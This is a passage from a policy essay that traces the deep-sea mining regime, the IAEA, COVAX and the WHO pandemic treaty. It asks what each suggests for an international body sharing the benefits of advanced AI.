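The Senate still has not consented to ratification, and the Agreement let governments that had not ratified take part provisionally only until November 1998. In *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation, argues that the treaty's supporters quote Reagan selectively to suggest that he objected only to the mining provisions. His July statement supports their reading, since every problem he listed concerned the seabed. But in January 1982 he had also required that the treaty set no "undesirable precedents for international organizations".

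That condition was harder to meet by redrafting the treaty. Bandow (1982), a former deputy American representative at the negotiations, wrote in a letter that July that the treaty "institutionalizes international income redistribution under the control of the third world". Negotiators could remove the technology clause, but they could not satisfy opponents of redistribution without abandoning the common heritage principle.

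### What countries have received so far

The Authority has shared no mining revenue, because no company has begun commercial mining under its rules. It has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against the industry. Developing countries have received smaller benefits, such as training. Germany's geological institute, for example, is offering four at-sea training places to candidates from developing states under an exploration contract it signed in 2006, according to the International Seabed Authority's *BGR (PMN) At-Sea Training Programme 2027* (2026).

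The 1994 changes may have cost the Authority some income that didn't depend on mining. Under the original terms, 31 contracts would have brought in $31 million a year in fixed fees, but the Agreement postponed the annual fee until commercial production begins. The $31 million is an upper limit, since fewer companies might have signed at that price, and the Authority would have had to pay its running costs first.

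No royalty rate has replaced those of 1982. The Agreement sets only principles. Payments must be within the range that miners of the same metals pay on land, the system should be simple, and the Authority can apply later changes to an existing contract only if the company agrees. The last principle protects investors but would make it hard to raise the rate if seabed mining turned out to be very profitable.

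The eventual payments to each country might be modest. Suppose ten mines each sold $500 million of metal a year and paid the old starting rate of 5%. Together they would pay $250 million a year. If 130 developing countries divided it equally, each would get less than $2 million, before the Authority deducted its costs or set aside money for countries whose mines had suffered. The treaty lets the Authority choose the formula, so the shares might not be equal.

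The rates and the formula still depend on negotiations in Jamaica. *Tiefseebergbau* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that the Authority's 2026 session ended without agreement on a mining code, the regulations for commercial extraction. American pressure is one reason for the delay, and opposition to mining is another. More than 40 governments, including Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom, oppose mining in international waters until scientists know more about the environmental risks, the Center for Biological Diversity reports. These governments may prefer having no code to having one that brings in royalties quickly.

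### The American route around the Authority

In April 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to facilitate deep-sea mining under American law, including in areas beyond national jurisdiction. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, soon announced that it would seek permission through its American subsidiary, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). The firm also owns two companies that hold exploration contracts from the Authority. Nauru sponsors one, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), and Tonga sponsors the other.

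The applications go to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act. *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026) reports that a second firm, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., said in June 2026 that its application had passed an early compliance test. NOAA later certified The Metals Company's application to explore. Conservation groups, including the Center for Biological Diversity, sued on 30 September, arguing that the agency had withheld documents the public had a right to review, according to the Center's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (Marine Technology News, 2026) reports that The Metals Company expects NOAA to decide by mid-December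 2026 on both an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit.

China, a party to the Convention, said through its foreign ministry in April 2025 that the American order violated international law. The Authority has acted more cautiously. Its Council asked for an inquiry into whether contractors had broken their obligations, and required that the contractors and their sponsoring states be given a chance to respond. The two subsidiaries took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, in the first contentious cases the Chamber has heard. As EJIL: Talk! explains, the Chamber's orders of 18 July 2026 guide how the Authority should use its powers while the cases continue, but do not settle who is right.

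That same month the Council postponed the mining rules again and extended a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026) reports that the contract was NORI's. The Authority may have had little choice, because the 1994 Agreement requires it to grant an extension if the contractor has tried in good faith to follow its plan but could not finish preparing to mine for reasons beyond its control, or if economic conditions do not justify mining. The Metals Company therefore still has a stake in the international system while it seeks to mine under American law.

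The Convention also forbids its members to recognise rights to minerals that anyone takes from the Area outside the treaty's rules. If members apply this strictly, a miner with only an American licence could have trouble selling its metal in most of the world. No government has yet had to decide what to do with a cargo of such metal. If the American market is large enough by itself, this ban may do little to discourage mining.

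### What the concessions bought

This history is often taken as a warning against weakening a treaty to win over a great power. Developing countries gave up guaranteed funding for the Enterprise, compulsory access to technology, production limits and fixed payments. The United States still stayed out, even though the drafters had reserved a Council seat for it, and is now preparing to license mining on its own.

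Yet the concessions won over other industrial countries. Britain, which had rejected the 1982 terms, later joined, and Germany both joined and took out contracts. No one can show that the original terms would have delivered more money, since no one has mined commercially under either version. The clearest mistake was letting the Agreement take effect without American ratification. It required acceptance by 40 states, including seven from a list of pioneers in seabed mining, at least five of them developed countries. The United States could therefore see the terms improve without giving anything in return.

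A future body could grant some concessions only if the state that asked for them ratifies the treaty. This would suit a reserved seat or a special veto, which matter only to one country. It would suit concessions on technology transfer less well, because British and German companies also wanted the seabed treaty's clause on it removed. It would not persuade a government whose legislature objects to the principle of sharing.

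### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Convention could give seabed minerals to mankind because they lay outside every state's territory and nobody had yet mined them. AI companies already own their models and chips and operate under the laws of the states where they are based. A treaty that declared AI a common heritage would have to take a share of existing private property, or persuade frontier AI states to tax it. Even for seabed minerals, the common heritage principle applies only beyond national jurisdiction. Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, reports that the United States awarded its first such leases in November 2026, in its own federal waters. A company had bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres there, and the Authority has no claim to that money.

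The Authority also has leverage over mining companies. A company needs a contract with the Authority to obtain a title that other members will recognise, so the Authority can demand payment or a reserved site in return. AI developers need no international permission to train a model or sell access to it, so a global AI body would need another source of leverage, such as a market that its members agreed to open only to companies that paid.

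Compulsory technology transfer is a closer parallel, because mining equipment and know-how, like AI models, belonged to private companies in powerful states. The United States and Britain both specifically rejected the treaty's clause requiring it in 1982, even though the owners would have received a commercial price. Mining technology was much less important militarily than advanced AI, so worries about relative gains should make a similar clause for AI even harder to agree on.

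The reserved-area rule is also hard to apply to AI. Only one operator can use a mine site at a time, so two sites of equal value make a fair division. Computing time is roughly similar, and an AI body could ask a company to set aside part of a data centre. A model is different because the company can give others a copy and still keep its own, but it would lose exclusive control and much of the model's commercial and strategic value.

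Delay would also cost developing countries more with AI than it did with seabed mining. They lost little royalty income during four decades of argument over the seabed, because there was no mining to tax. AI companies are already selling their products around the world, and a treaty that took as long to negotiate would miss all the revenue they earned in the meantime.

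## The nuclear agency that Cold War rivals built together

The United States stayed out of the seabed treaty even after other governments rewrote it to meet American objections. Nuclear energy is the strongest evidence that great powers can build an institution together despite their rivalry. In 1956, during their nuclear arms race, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to found the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its job was, and still is, to help other countries use nuclear technology and to check that they do not use that help to build bombs.

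### Two plans for sharing the atom

In June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, had proposed a far more ambitious agency. It would own all the world's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb, and would begin by taking an inventory of uranium everywhere. According to the IAEA, this would have brought foreign staff into the Soviet Union long before the United States had to surrender its weapons. Moscow wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first. This was the commitment problem, because each government wanted the other to act first and trust it to follow. The commission argued about inspectors' access for six years, as *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) recounts, and the UN dissolved it in 1952.

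The plan in President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953 required much less trust. The main nuclear powers would each give some uranium and fissile material to a new agency, which would store and distribute it for peaceful uses, especially electricity in regions short of power. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956) records that Eisenhower thought the contributions could start small and that governments could begin without first agreeing on worldwide inspection. He did not explicitly mention safeguards, the checks that later became the agency's best-known work.

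The Soviet government at first refused to discuss an agency until other powers had renounced the use of nuclear weapons. It also objected that power stations would produce more weapons material, which was correct, since reactors make plutonium. In July 1954 the United States replied that it felt free to go ahead with other countries. Moscow had dropped its condition by late November, and in December the UN General Assembly approved the idea unanimously. Physics Today's *Atoms for Peace Proposal* (1955) reports that the Soviet bloc voted in favour even though it had failed to place the agency under the Security Council. The timing suggests that Moscow preferred joining a flawed agency to being left out of an American one.

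Twelve countries, including both superpowers, revised an American draft in early 1956, and 86 states debated the result in New York that autumn. Any change needed a two-thirds majority. *Observations on the IAEA Conference* (Smith, 1956), a confidential American memorandum, reports that about 30 of some 60 amendments passed, none of them over American opposition.

### Why both governments agreed

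In his memorandum, written a week after the conference, Smith saw "little or no mutuality of interest" between the rivals and thought they were cooperating in pursuit of opposing political aims. The Soviet delegates wanted seats for their allies, and they wanted to be on record defending poor countries' sovereignty and communist China's right to join. American motives were partly similar. According to the State Department's history, Eisenhower's speech countered a successful Soviet campaign to ban nuclear weapons and won the United States unusual goodwill. Both powers were courting third countries, and if either had stayed away, the other could have made its case to them unopposed.

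Members also had to contribute little. Smith complained that the Soviet Union had enjoyed a "free ride", gaining a leading position in the agency with no duty to contribute anything. The Statute of the IAEA lets members decide how much material to offer, and the agency normally has to pay for it. The United States offered 5,000 of the 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235 it had allotted for foreign use. Smith heard no other delegate comment on the offer. He suspected that many governments preferred to deal directly with Washington, and thought they might have welcomed the equivalent in cash much more warmly.

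In 1956, Smith found little sign in Moscow of the interest in preventing new nuclear-armed states that people often say led the superpowers to build the agency. That common interest mattered enormously later, but at the time the Soviet delegates showed no specific interest in what diplomats called the fourth-nation problem, the prospect of another country joining the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain in having the bomb. They suggested that a recipient's promise of peaceful use, with periodic reports, would be enough control.

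The Soviet position changed in 1963. Fischer (2007), in *Nuclear Safeguards*, gives three probable reasons: relations with Washington had improved after the Cuban missile crisis, China had become a harsh critic after receiving Soviet help with its bomb, and West Germany was developing a nuclear industry. He thinks the last mattered most. Fischer helped to draft the Statute as a South African diplomat and then worked for the agency for 25 years, so he knew the negotiations well but was not neutral.

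Scholars disagree about which causes of superpower cooperation mattered most. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) traces the cooperation to the trouble that earlier proliferation had caused inside each alliance. In a review published by the International Security Studies Forum, Nuti puts more weight on Soviet fear of West Germany and on the Soviet Union reaching nuclear parity. The rivals had founded the agency for influence, giving up little to do so. On any of these accounts, it was years before they had a strong common interest and a serious joint use for the agency.

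### Who controls the agency

The Statute gives the agency's main powers to a Board of Governors, which now has 35 members. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight world regions has none of the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced country in that region. A General Conference, in which every member country has one vote, elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, with a fixed number for each region.

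This formula has kept both superpowers on the Board without naming them, but it gives them no veto. The Board decides most questions by simple majority and the size of the budget by two-thirds. The United States insisted on much stronger protection in the seabed negotiations, probably because that treaty's Council could impose costs on American companies. The IAEA's Board cannot order a country to donate uranium, so a superpower loses less when it is outvoted. Neither superpower could have blocked the agency by refusing to ratify, because the Statute needed only 18 ratifications, including any three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States.

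Countries with little nuclear technology objected from the start. According to Mayhew, India's delegate warned in the 1956 talks that a Board dominated by a few industrial states would produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. At the first election, in 1957, Morocco failed to win a seat that some governments believed was reserved for its region by informal agreement. In 1961 the General Conference voted to enlarge the Board from 23 seats to 25, mainly to help Africa and the Middle East, but at the same session it again elected no African country. Britain then proposed inviting two African states to attend without a vote. Ghana and Tunisia accepted, although some governors called this "second-class membership".

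The Soviet Union used the dispute to demand a Board divided equally between socialist, capitalist and neutral countries, but won little support. Members have quarrelled over seats ever since. They approved another enlargement of the Board in 1999, but it had not taken effect by 2026 because two-thirds of all members, or 118 of 177, must formally accept a change to the Statute.

### How inspection became the price of help

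The drafters tied inspection to individual projects. A government that wants a research reactor, for example, submits a plan, and the agency may send an expert to examine it. The Board considers whether the project is useful and safe and whether the country could obtain the equipment without help. It also considers the special needs of poorer regions. If the Board approves, the recipient signs an agreement promising not to use the assistance for any military purpose and to accept safeguards on the project.

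The agency can then examine the reactor's design, require operating records and send inspectors. The inspectors report any violation to the Director General, who passes it to the Board. The Board tells the country to correct the problem and informs all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the country still does not comply, the Board can stop the assistance and ask for the materials back. Anything the country built without help remained outside the system.

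For several years the agency had almost nothing to inspect. By 1957 uranium was plentiful and economic nuclear power was still far off, so Eisenhower's bank of fissile material would have had few customers. According to Fischer's *Looking back* (1987), most American supplies went abroad under direct agreements that bypassed the agency. The agency stayed useful through training and work with radioisotopes, which are radioactive forms of elements used in medicine, farming and industry.

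The Board did not approve its first safeguards agreement until 1959, for a small Japanese reactor, and several members opposed it. Soviet officials compared safeguards to a spider's web that would trap developing countries. India accepted them only once it was clear that it could not get American technology without them. The first general rules, adopted in 1961, were cautious. Inspectors had to give at least a week's notice of a routine visit and follow routes that the host government chose. After the Soviet Union changed its policy in 1963, the Board soon extended the rules to nuclear plants of every size and almost every type. Canada, Britain and the United States could then ask the agency to monitor reactors they were supplying to India, Japan and other countries.

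### The bargain of 1968

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, turned this patchwork into a general exchange. It recognises the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) as nuclear-weapon states. Every other member promises under Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires them to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, including what they produce themselves. Article IV affirms their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for that purpose.

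Article III of the treaty also forbids members to supply nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is under IAEA safeguards. Fischer explains that the United States could therefore not have kept fuelling reactors in Belgium, Italy and West Germany if those countries had not joined. All three ratified the treaty in 1975. Conditional access worked here partly because reactors regularly need new fuel, so a supplier can stop deliveries even after a reactor is running.

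These countries had bargaining power too. A treaty without West Germany and Japan would have achieved little, and both worried that inspectors might steal industrial secrets. Negotiators therefore limited routine inspections to agreed points in facilities that the government had declared. Iraq, a party to the treaty since 1969, exploited this limit to run a large weapons programme that inspectors did not discover until 1991. The agency then began to look for undeclared activities as well.

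Coe and Vaynman argue that the bargain and the threat of punishment depended on each other. Because most countries joined willingly, the holdouts were few enough for the superpowers to coerce. Neither superpower could easily have coerced them alone, because each protected its own allies.

### What recipients get

The agency pays for much of its development work from a Technical Cooperation Fund. Governments agree on an annual target and a suggested share for each member, but payment is voluntary. The target was €96 million in 2024. Of 177 members, 111 paid their share in full that year, 16 paid part and 50 paid nothing, according to the IAEA. In 2023, only 82 of 175 members paid in full.

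The shortfall is smaller than the number of non-payers suggests, because many countries owe very small shares. AllMind AI, which publishes automated summaries, puts payments at 95% of the target in what appears to be a recent full year. Its summary of a later IAEA statement gives €70.6 million by the end of October, or 72.1%, apparently for 2025. Spread evenly over the 151 countries and territories that receive support, a target of €96 million would provide only about €640,000 each.

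Safeguards have a more secure source of money. They are funded mainly from the regular budget, which members must pay into according to a scale based on the UN's. A country that falls two years behind can lose its vote. According to the IAEA's accounts, compulsory contributions brought in €423.3 million in 2024. Nuclear verification takes more than a third of the regular budget, or roughly €160 million, and the fund's target is about three-fifths of that €160 million. Compulsory income rose by 2% in 2024, while voluntary cash contributions of all kinds fell by 11.4%.

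This comparison leaves out the laboratories and staff that the regular budget supports to help developing countries, as well as the money donors give for particular projects. EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, counts more than €26 million in contributions from EU members and the European Commission in 2025. Even so, the task that matters most to recipients depends on what donors choose to give each year, without the guaranteed funding that supports the nuclear powers' main priority.

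In February 2026 the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries, complained that both the regular budget and the fund were below what it considered necessary. The fund's target for 2027 is €98 million, barely 2% above the 2024 target, so inflation has probably reduced its real value. Donors have a different complaint, about how the agency divides the money. Australia's permanent mission in Vienna wants a larger share to reach the least developed countries and small island states.

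### India's test and the exporters' club

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. Its plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully and described the test as a peaceful explosion, but IAEA inspectors had no right to monitor the reactor. Soviet delegates had considered a similar arrangement sufficient in 1956. India had refused to join the NPT, so it had not broken that treaty.

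The main exporters, including both superpowers, began meeting in London the next year. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and in 1978 published common rules for nuclear exports. The rules urged particular restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, the two routes to bomb material. In 1992 the group decided to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material before major sales.

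Many developing countries regarded the group as a cartel that had rewritten Article IV without them. A country could obey the NPT in full and still find nobody willing to sell it an enrichment plant. Exporters could reply that Article IV protects only peaceful uses and that an enrichment plant brings its owner much closer to a bomb. The case for equal treatment became harder to answer in 2008, when the group, at American urging, exempted India from its safeguards requirement even though India had not joined the treaty.

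The complaint of underdelivery also stems from the recipients' unequal bargaining power. West Germany and Japan could have built nuclear weapons, so the superpowers had good reason to satisfy them. A poor country with no nuclear industry had no such leverage, because it was giving up an option it could not have used for decades.

### Whether the help spread weapons

Quantitative studies disagree about how dangerous the sharing was. In 2009 Matthew Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements between pairs of countries, signed from 1950 to 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Training scientists and supplying ordinary reactors also raised the risk. Matthew Kroenig, also in 2009, focused on a narrower category, which he called sensitive assistance,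 such as help with designing bombs or making weapons-grade material. He found that countries that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than similar countries that did not.

In a 2014 study, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries receiving more technical cooperation related to the nuclear fuel cycle from the IAEA itself were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is the most uncomfortable finding for the agency, but it does not concern the medical and farming projects that make up much of its work.

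A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to request reactors and training, so these correlations may partly reflect who asks for help. Researchers can control for threats and wealth, but they can't observe secret intentions directly. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that nuclear energy programmes seldom lead to weapons, because they attract scrutiny and give a country more to lose from sanctions. Coe and Vaynman go further and conclude that the non-proliferation regime as a whole substantially reduced the spread of weapons, contrary to earlier studies. Both sets of findings could be right if some assistance made bombs easier to build while the treaty, backed by superpower pressure, persuaded more countries not to try.

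### How far the analogy reaches AI

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) takes the IAEA as one model for a body that would set AI safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance. It also cites the agency's fuel bank and the international authority proposed after the Second World War as precedents for a partnership that would give poorer countries access to advanced AI.

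The physical difference is large. Nuclear inspectors work much like auditors. For any plant they can calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant began with 100 kilograms of plutonium, received 20, shipped 15 and has 97 left, 8 kilograms are missing. The IAEA treats that amount as roughly enough for one bomb. Measurement errors complicate the sum, but theft still leaves a shortfall. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. The Board can also ask for uranium back, whereas a country that returned a model could keep a copy.

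Chips are a better match, since inspectors can count them. But Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a dangerous capability that needed 10,000 chips today would need 1,000 after two years and 100 after four. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall at a comparable rate. Counting chips could therefore help inspectors monitor the newest systems for a time, but they would gradually lose track of older capabilities. Access to AI through a company's own servers is more like reactor fuel, because the supplier can cut it off.

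Peaceful and military uses are also easier to separate in nuclear technology. Fischer, in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), writes that the agency has transferred nuclear power technology relatively rarely. Far more often, it has supported small projects using radioisotopes and radiation, and changes in international politics seldom disrupted them. A cancer clinic's radiation source cannot be turned into a nuclear warhead. In AI, crop data, language datasets and training courses might be similarly safe to share, unlike powerful general-purpose models.

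Another obstacle is that private companies own the frontier models. Eisenhower could offer uranium because his government owned it, and American law did not allow private ownership of such material until 1964. A president who wanted to offer frontier models would have to buy access from companies or compel them to provide it. The companies would probably resist inspection as West German and Japanese industry did, and with more reason, because an inspector who learned how a model was trained could leave with much of what makes it valuable. This makes an agreement harder but not impossible, since governments have long required private nuclear operators to admit inspectors.

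The shared interest may be the hardest part to reproduce. Ho and colleagues suggest that the major powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems, but expect adequate monitoring across geopolitical divides to be very difficult. Washington and Beijing could also plausibly share an interest in keeping AI that can help design biological weapons away from terrorists, since both would suffer from an attack. As with non-proliferation, this would require more restraint from others than from the two leaders.

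However, the superpowers of the 1960s each worried about particular countries, and an ally or neighbour that acquired a nuclear weapon could upset their whole security policy. It is hard to name a third country whose progress in AI alarms both the United States and China in that way, and each worries more about the other. Both also have commercial reasons to spread their AI technology, whereas neither superpower had a similar interest in selling atomic bombs.

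Even when rivals find a common interest, their cooperation may not last. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns that competition among the United States, China and Russia is eroding the non-proliferation system that superpower cooperation once supported.

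## Vaccine and pathogen sharing since COVID-19

In its early years, the nuclear agency had little that its members urgently wanted. In early 2021, by contrast, almost every government wanted the same few vaccines at once. Factories could not make enough for all of them, and people died because of delays. Governments had agreed on a sharing scheme before any vaccine existed, so the pandemic tested whether they would keep such promises when supplies were short.

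### The design of COVAX

COVAX was a global scheme for buying COVID-19 vaccines and distributing them fairly. TIME traces the idea to a white paper written in March 2020 by Richard Hatchett, the head of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research. He expected rich countries to hoard any doses that became available. CEPI launched COVAX the next month with the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN children's fund UNICEF and Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries.

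COVAX pooled its members' orders and spread them over many candidate vaccines, so that no member depended on one that might fail. Richer, "self-financing" members paid for their own doses, partly in advance, while donors paid for the doses of 92 low- and middle-income economies (*COVAX, vaccine donations and the politics of global vaccine inequity*). COVAX would at first allocate doses in proportion to population, until each country, rich or poor, could vaccinate 20% of its people (*Public Health and Political Corporate Social Responsibility*).

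Self-financing members of COVAX could also buy directly from manufacturers. *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* reports that COVAX encouraged them to treat it as an insurance policy. These terms made joining easy, and more than 190 participants eventually joined. But a rich government could join and still buy ahead of everyone else, so membership did not prevent the hoarding that Hatchett feared.

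### Promises and deliveries in 2021

COVAX aimed to provide at least 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. Its first shipments left in late February. By the end of March it had delivered 38 million doses, though it had expected to deliver up to 100 million, according to *The Race for Global Equitable Access to COVID-19 Vaccines*. The same article cites WHO figures showing that high-income and upper-middle-income countries received 87% of the first 700 million doses administered worldwide, while low-income countries received 0.2%.

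By September 2021, COVAX had distributed 190 million doses, 4% of those administered worldwide, according to *The COVID-19 pandemic and access to vaccines in Latin America*. It later cut its target for the year to 1.4 billion doses and delivered its billionth dose on 15 January 2022, according to *Covid-19 Vaccines Global Access (COVAX)*.

The consultancy Itad's evaluation of the scheme is more favourable about the year as a whole. COVAX distributed almost 1 billion doses in 2021, about half its original target, but low- and middle-income countries received 833 million of them, about 88% of the 950 million planned for those countries. Most of the shortfall was in doses planned for richer members, many of which had bought their own.

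About four-fifths of the year's doses arrived after the September count, too late to protect health workers infected earlier in the year. COVAX had delivered almost 2 billion doses by the time it closed in 2023, according to Itad's *Lessons from COVAX* (2026), so it roughly met its original target two years late.

### Why the doses came late

Rich governments ordered vaccines before COVAX did, and Gavi (2022) explains in a white paper that manufacturers filled those earlier orders first. If a company makes 50 million doses a month and rich governments have already ordered 300 million, COVAX gets its first dose in the seventh month, even if it pays the same price. Gavi helped run COVAX and has an interest in blaming others, but Itad also lists hoarding by high-income countries among the causes of the delay.

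COVAX ordered late partly because it had no money when it started. Wealthy governments could pay in advance for vaccines that might fail, while COVAX first had to find donors, each of which could wait for the others to pay. It met its 2020 fundraising target of $2 billion but still needed at least $4.6 billion for 2021. It eventually raised more than $12 billion, but much of the money came after other buyers had reserved the earliest doses.

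Gavi already had one way to get money sooner. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a facility backed by irrevocable, legally binding pledges from 11 governments, including Brazil and South Africa. It sells bonds to investors and repays them as the pledges come in. If a donor promises $10 million a year for ten years, Gavi can have most of the $100 million at the start. Tacheva and colleagues doubt that such tools could meet the world's needs for pandemic funding, and this facility supplied only 18% of Gavi's money between 2006 and 2023. Still, a later government cannot simply cancel its pledge, as it could with most aid promises.

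Export restrictions could stop doses that COVAX had already ordered, a problem that money alone would not have solved. Gavi says the restrictions affected most of the supply it expected in the first half of 2021. India, where COVAX's main early supplier made its vaccines, held back exports that spring as infections surged at home. Taylor, in *What have we learned in one year of COVAX?*, puts deliveries at 43 million by the scheme's first anniversary in April, only about 5 million more than at the end of March. India was itself eligible for subsidised doses, so hoarding by rich countries does not fully explain the shortage.

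Bilateral vaccine diplomacy probably explains less of the shortfall. China and Russia sold or donated their own vaccines directly to other governments. COVAX was not distributing those vaccines in early 2021, so the deals gave some countries doses they would otherwise have lacked, although the suppliers could choose recipients for political reasons. The United States bought heavily for its own population first and later became a large donor, partly through COVAX. Its early purchases therefore delayed COVAX more than its later diplomacy did.

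A global fund for AI computing power could face the same problems. It would have to wait if large companies had already reserved the next year's chips, and a government could refuse an export licence even after the fund had paid.

### What manufacturers would owe next time

Gavi's main recommendation was for poorer countries to receive doses at the same time as rich ones. The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO adopted on 20 May 2025, contains a rule of this kind (WHO, 2025). Article 12 sets up a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system, in which countries would quickly share samples of dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and manufacturers would share vaccines, treatments and tests in return.

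In a pandemic emergency, each "participating manufacturer" would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its production as it is made. It would have to donate at least 10% of production and reserve the rest for WHO at affordable prices, with some flexibility for different kinds of company. A factory making 50 million doses a month would set aside 10 million, at least half of them free. After six months WHO would have 60 million doses, whereas COVAX had none in the earlier example. WHO would distribute them according to health risk and need rather than population, with particular attention to developing countries.

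The treaty's 20% requirement covers only manufacturers that sign contracts with WHO, and the treaty leaves the definition of a participating manufacturer to an annex. *Pandemic treaty must secure rights for poorest*, an article on the science news site SciDev.Net, describes the requirement more broadly, as applying to companies in participating countries. The treaty sets no percentage for health emergencies short of a pandemic.

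According to the Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025), a fixed share of production was one of developing countries' main demands, and the last dispute in the talks was over technology transfer. Some governments wanted it to be strictly voluntary, and others wanted stronger obligations. The final text calls for transfer "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as "willingly undertaken". Industrial countries thus avoided the kind of compulsory transfer they had rejected in the seabed treaty.

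Governments are under less pressure to comply than the companies would be. The treaty's compliance mechanism must be "non-punitive", and disputes go to arbitration only if the governments involved agree. A party can leave after three years, including a year's notice. WHO would rely mainly on its contracts with companies. The same approach could suit AI, where private companies also own most of the valuable technology. But a contract with a manufacturer does not stop the manufacturer's government from blocking exports.

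None of this is in force. Governments cannot sign the treaty until they adopt the annex, and the treaty then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. If a pandemic came first, sharing would still be voluntary, as it was in 2021, though the resolution that WHO (2025) passed with the treaty urges states to act on its terms.

### Why the annex is unfinished

Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, extended it to May 2027, as WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms. Their ninth round ended on 13 November. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports considerable progress on both access and benefits, but no agreement. Three more rounds will follow between January and March.

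A central dispute is when companies' obligations should begin. Buder (2026) reports in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* that more than 80 states, many of them African, submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025. These would make access to pathogens conditional on enforceable obligations from the outset. The European Union and other industrialised countries replied that full obligations at the earliest stage of research could slow the work, burden small companies and encourage users to avoid the system. Negotiators must now decide whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms for WHO to build on.

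They also disagree about who should hold the data. Under the Africa Group's "federated" model, samples and sequences would stay with countries or regional centres. *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) explains that a user would register once, send a request and receive only the results of the analysis. A manufacturer would also have to sign a contract to donate 10% of its products and supply another 10% at cost. Critics, including the EU, fear delays. The Africa Group replies that a similar European network for genomic data answers queries in about 5 to 30 minutes.

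The EU's "hybrid" model would work with the several databases scientists already use to share sequences, some of which are open to anyone. Users would have legal obligations that depend on what type of user they are and how severe the emergency is. Sangeeta Shashikant of Third World Network, an advocacy group, objects that anonymous users could still obtain sequences without owing anything in return.

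Governments have yet to agree on even basic terms. In the September round, they discussed what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential and which laboratories and databases should take part (Ramakrishnan 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). The slow pace may be a fairly hopeful sign, because in Fearon's theory governments bargain hardest over terms they expect to be enforced.

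The United States and China are not the two main sides in these talks. China belongs to the Group for Equity, a bloc of 33 mostly developing and emerging countries that also includes India, Brazil and South Africa. The United States announced its withdrawal from WHO in January 2025 and took no part in the final agreement.

American withdrawal weakens the system in at least two ways. First, American companies could still sign contracts with WHO, but the treaty would not oblige their government to let the doses leave the country. Second, the United States has sought pathogens through separate deals. Health Policy Watch's *African Countries Affirm Support for Multilateral Pandemic Agreement* describes draft agreements under which African governments would share all information about pathogens with epidemic potential in exchange for aid against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Several of these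 governments had little power to refuse. If they accept, the United States could get the information without providing the vaccines a PABS contract would require.

### What makes a pathogen a bargaining chip

A country where a new disease appears may have samples that vaccine makers cannot get elsewhere. Indonesia used this leverage in 2007, when it stopped sharing bird flu samples because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which links sharing flu viruses to benefits. South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries, calls the framework successful and suggests it as a model for the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system.

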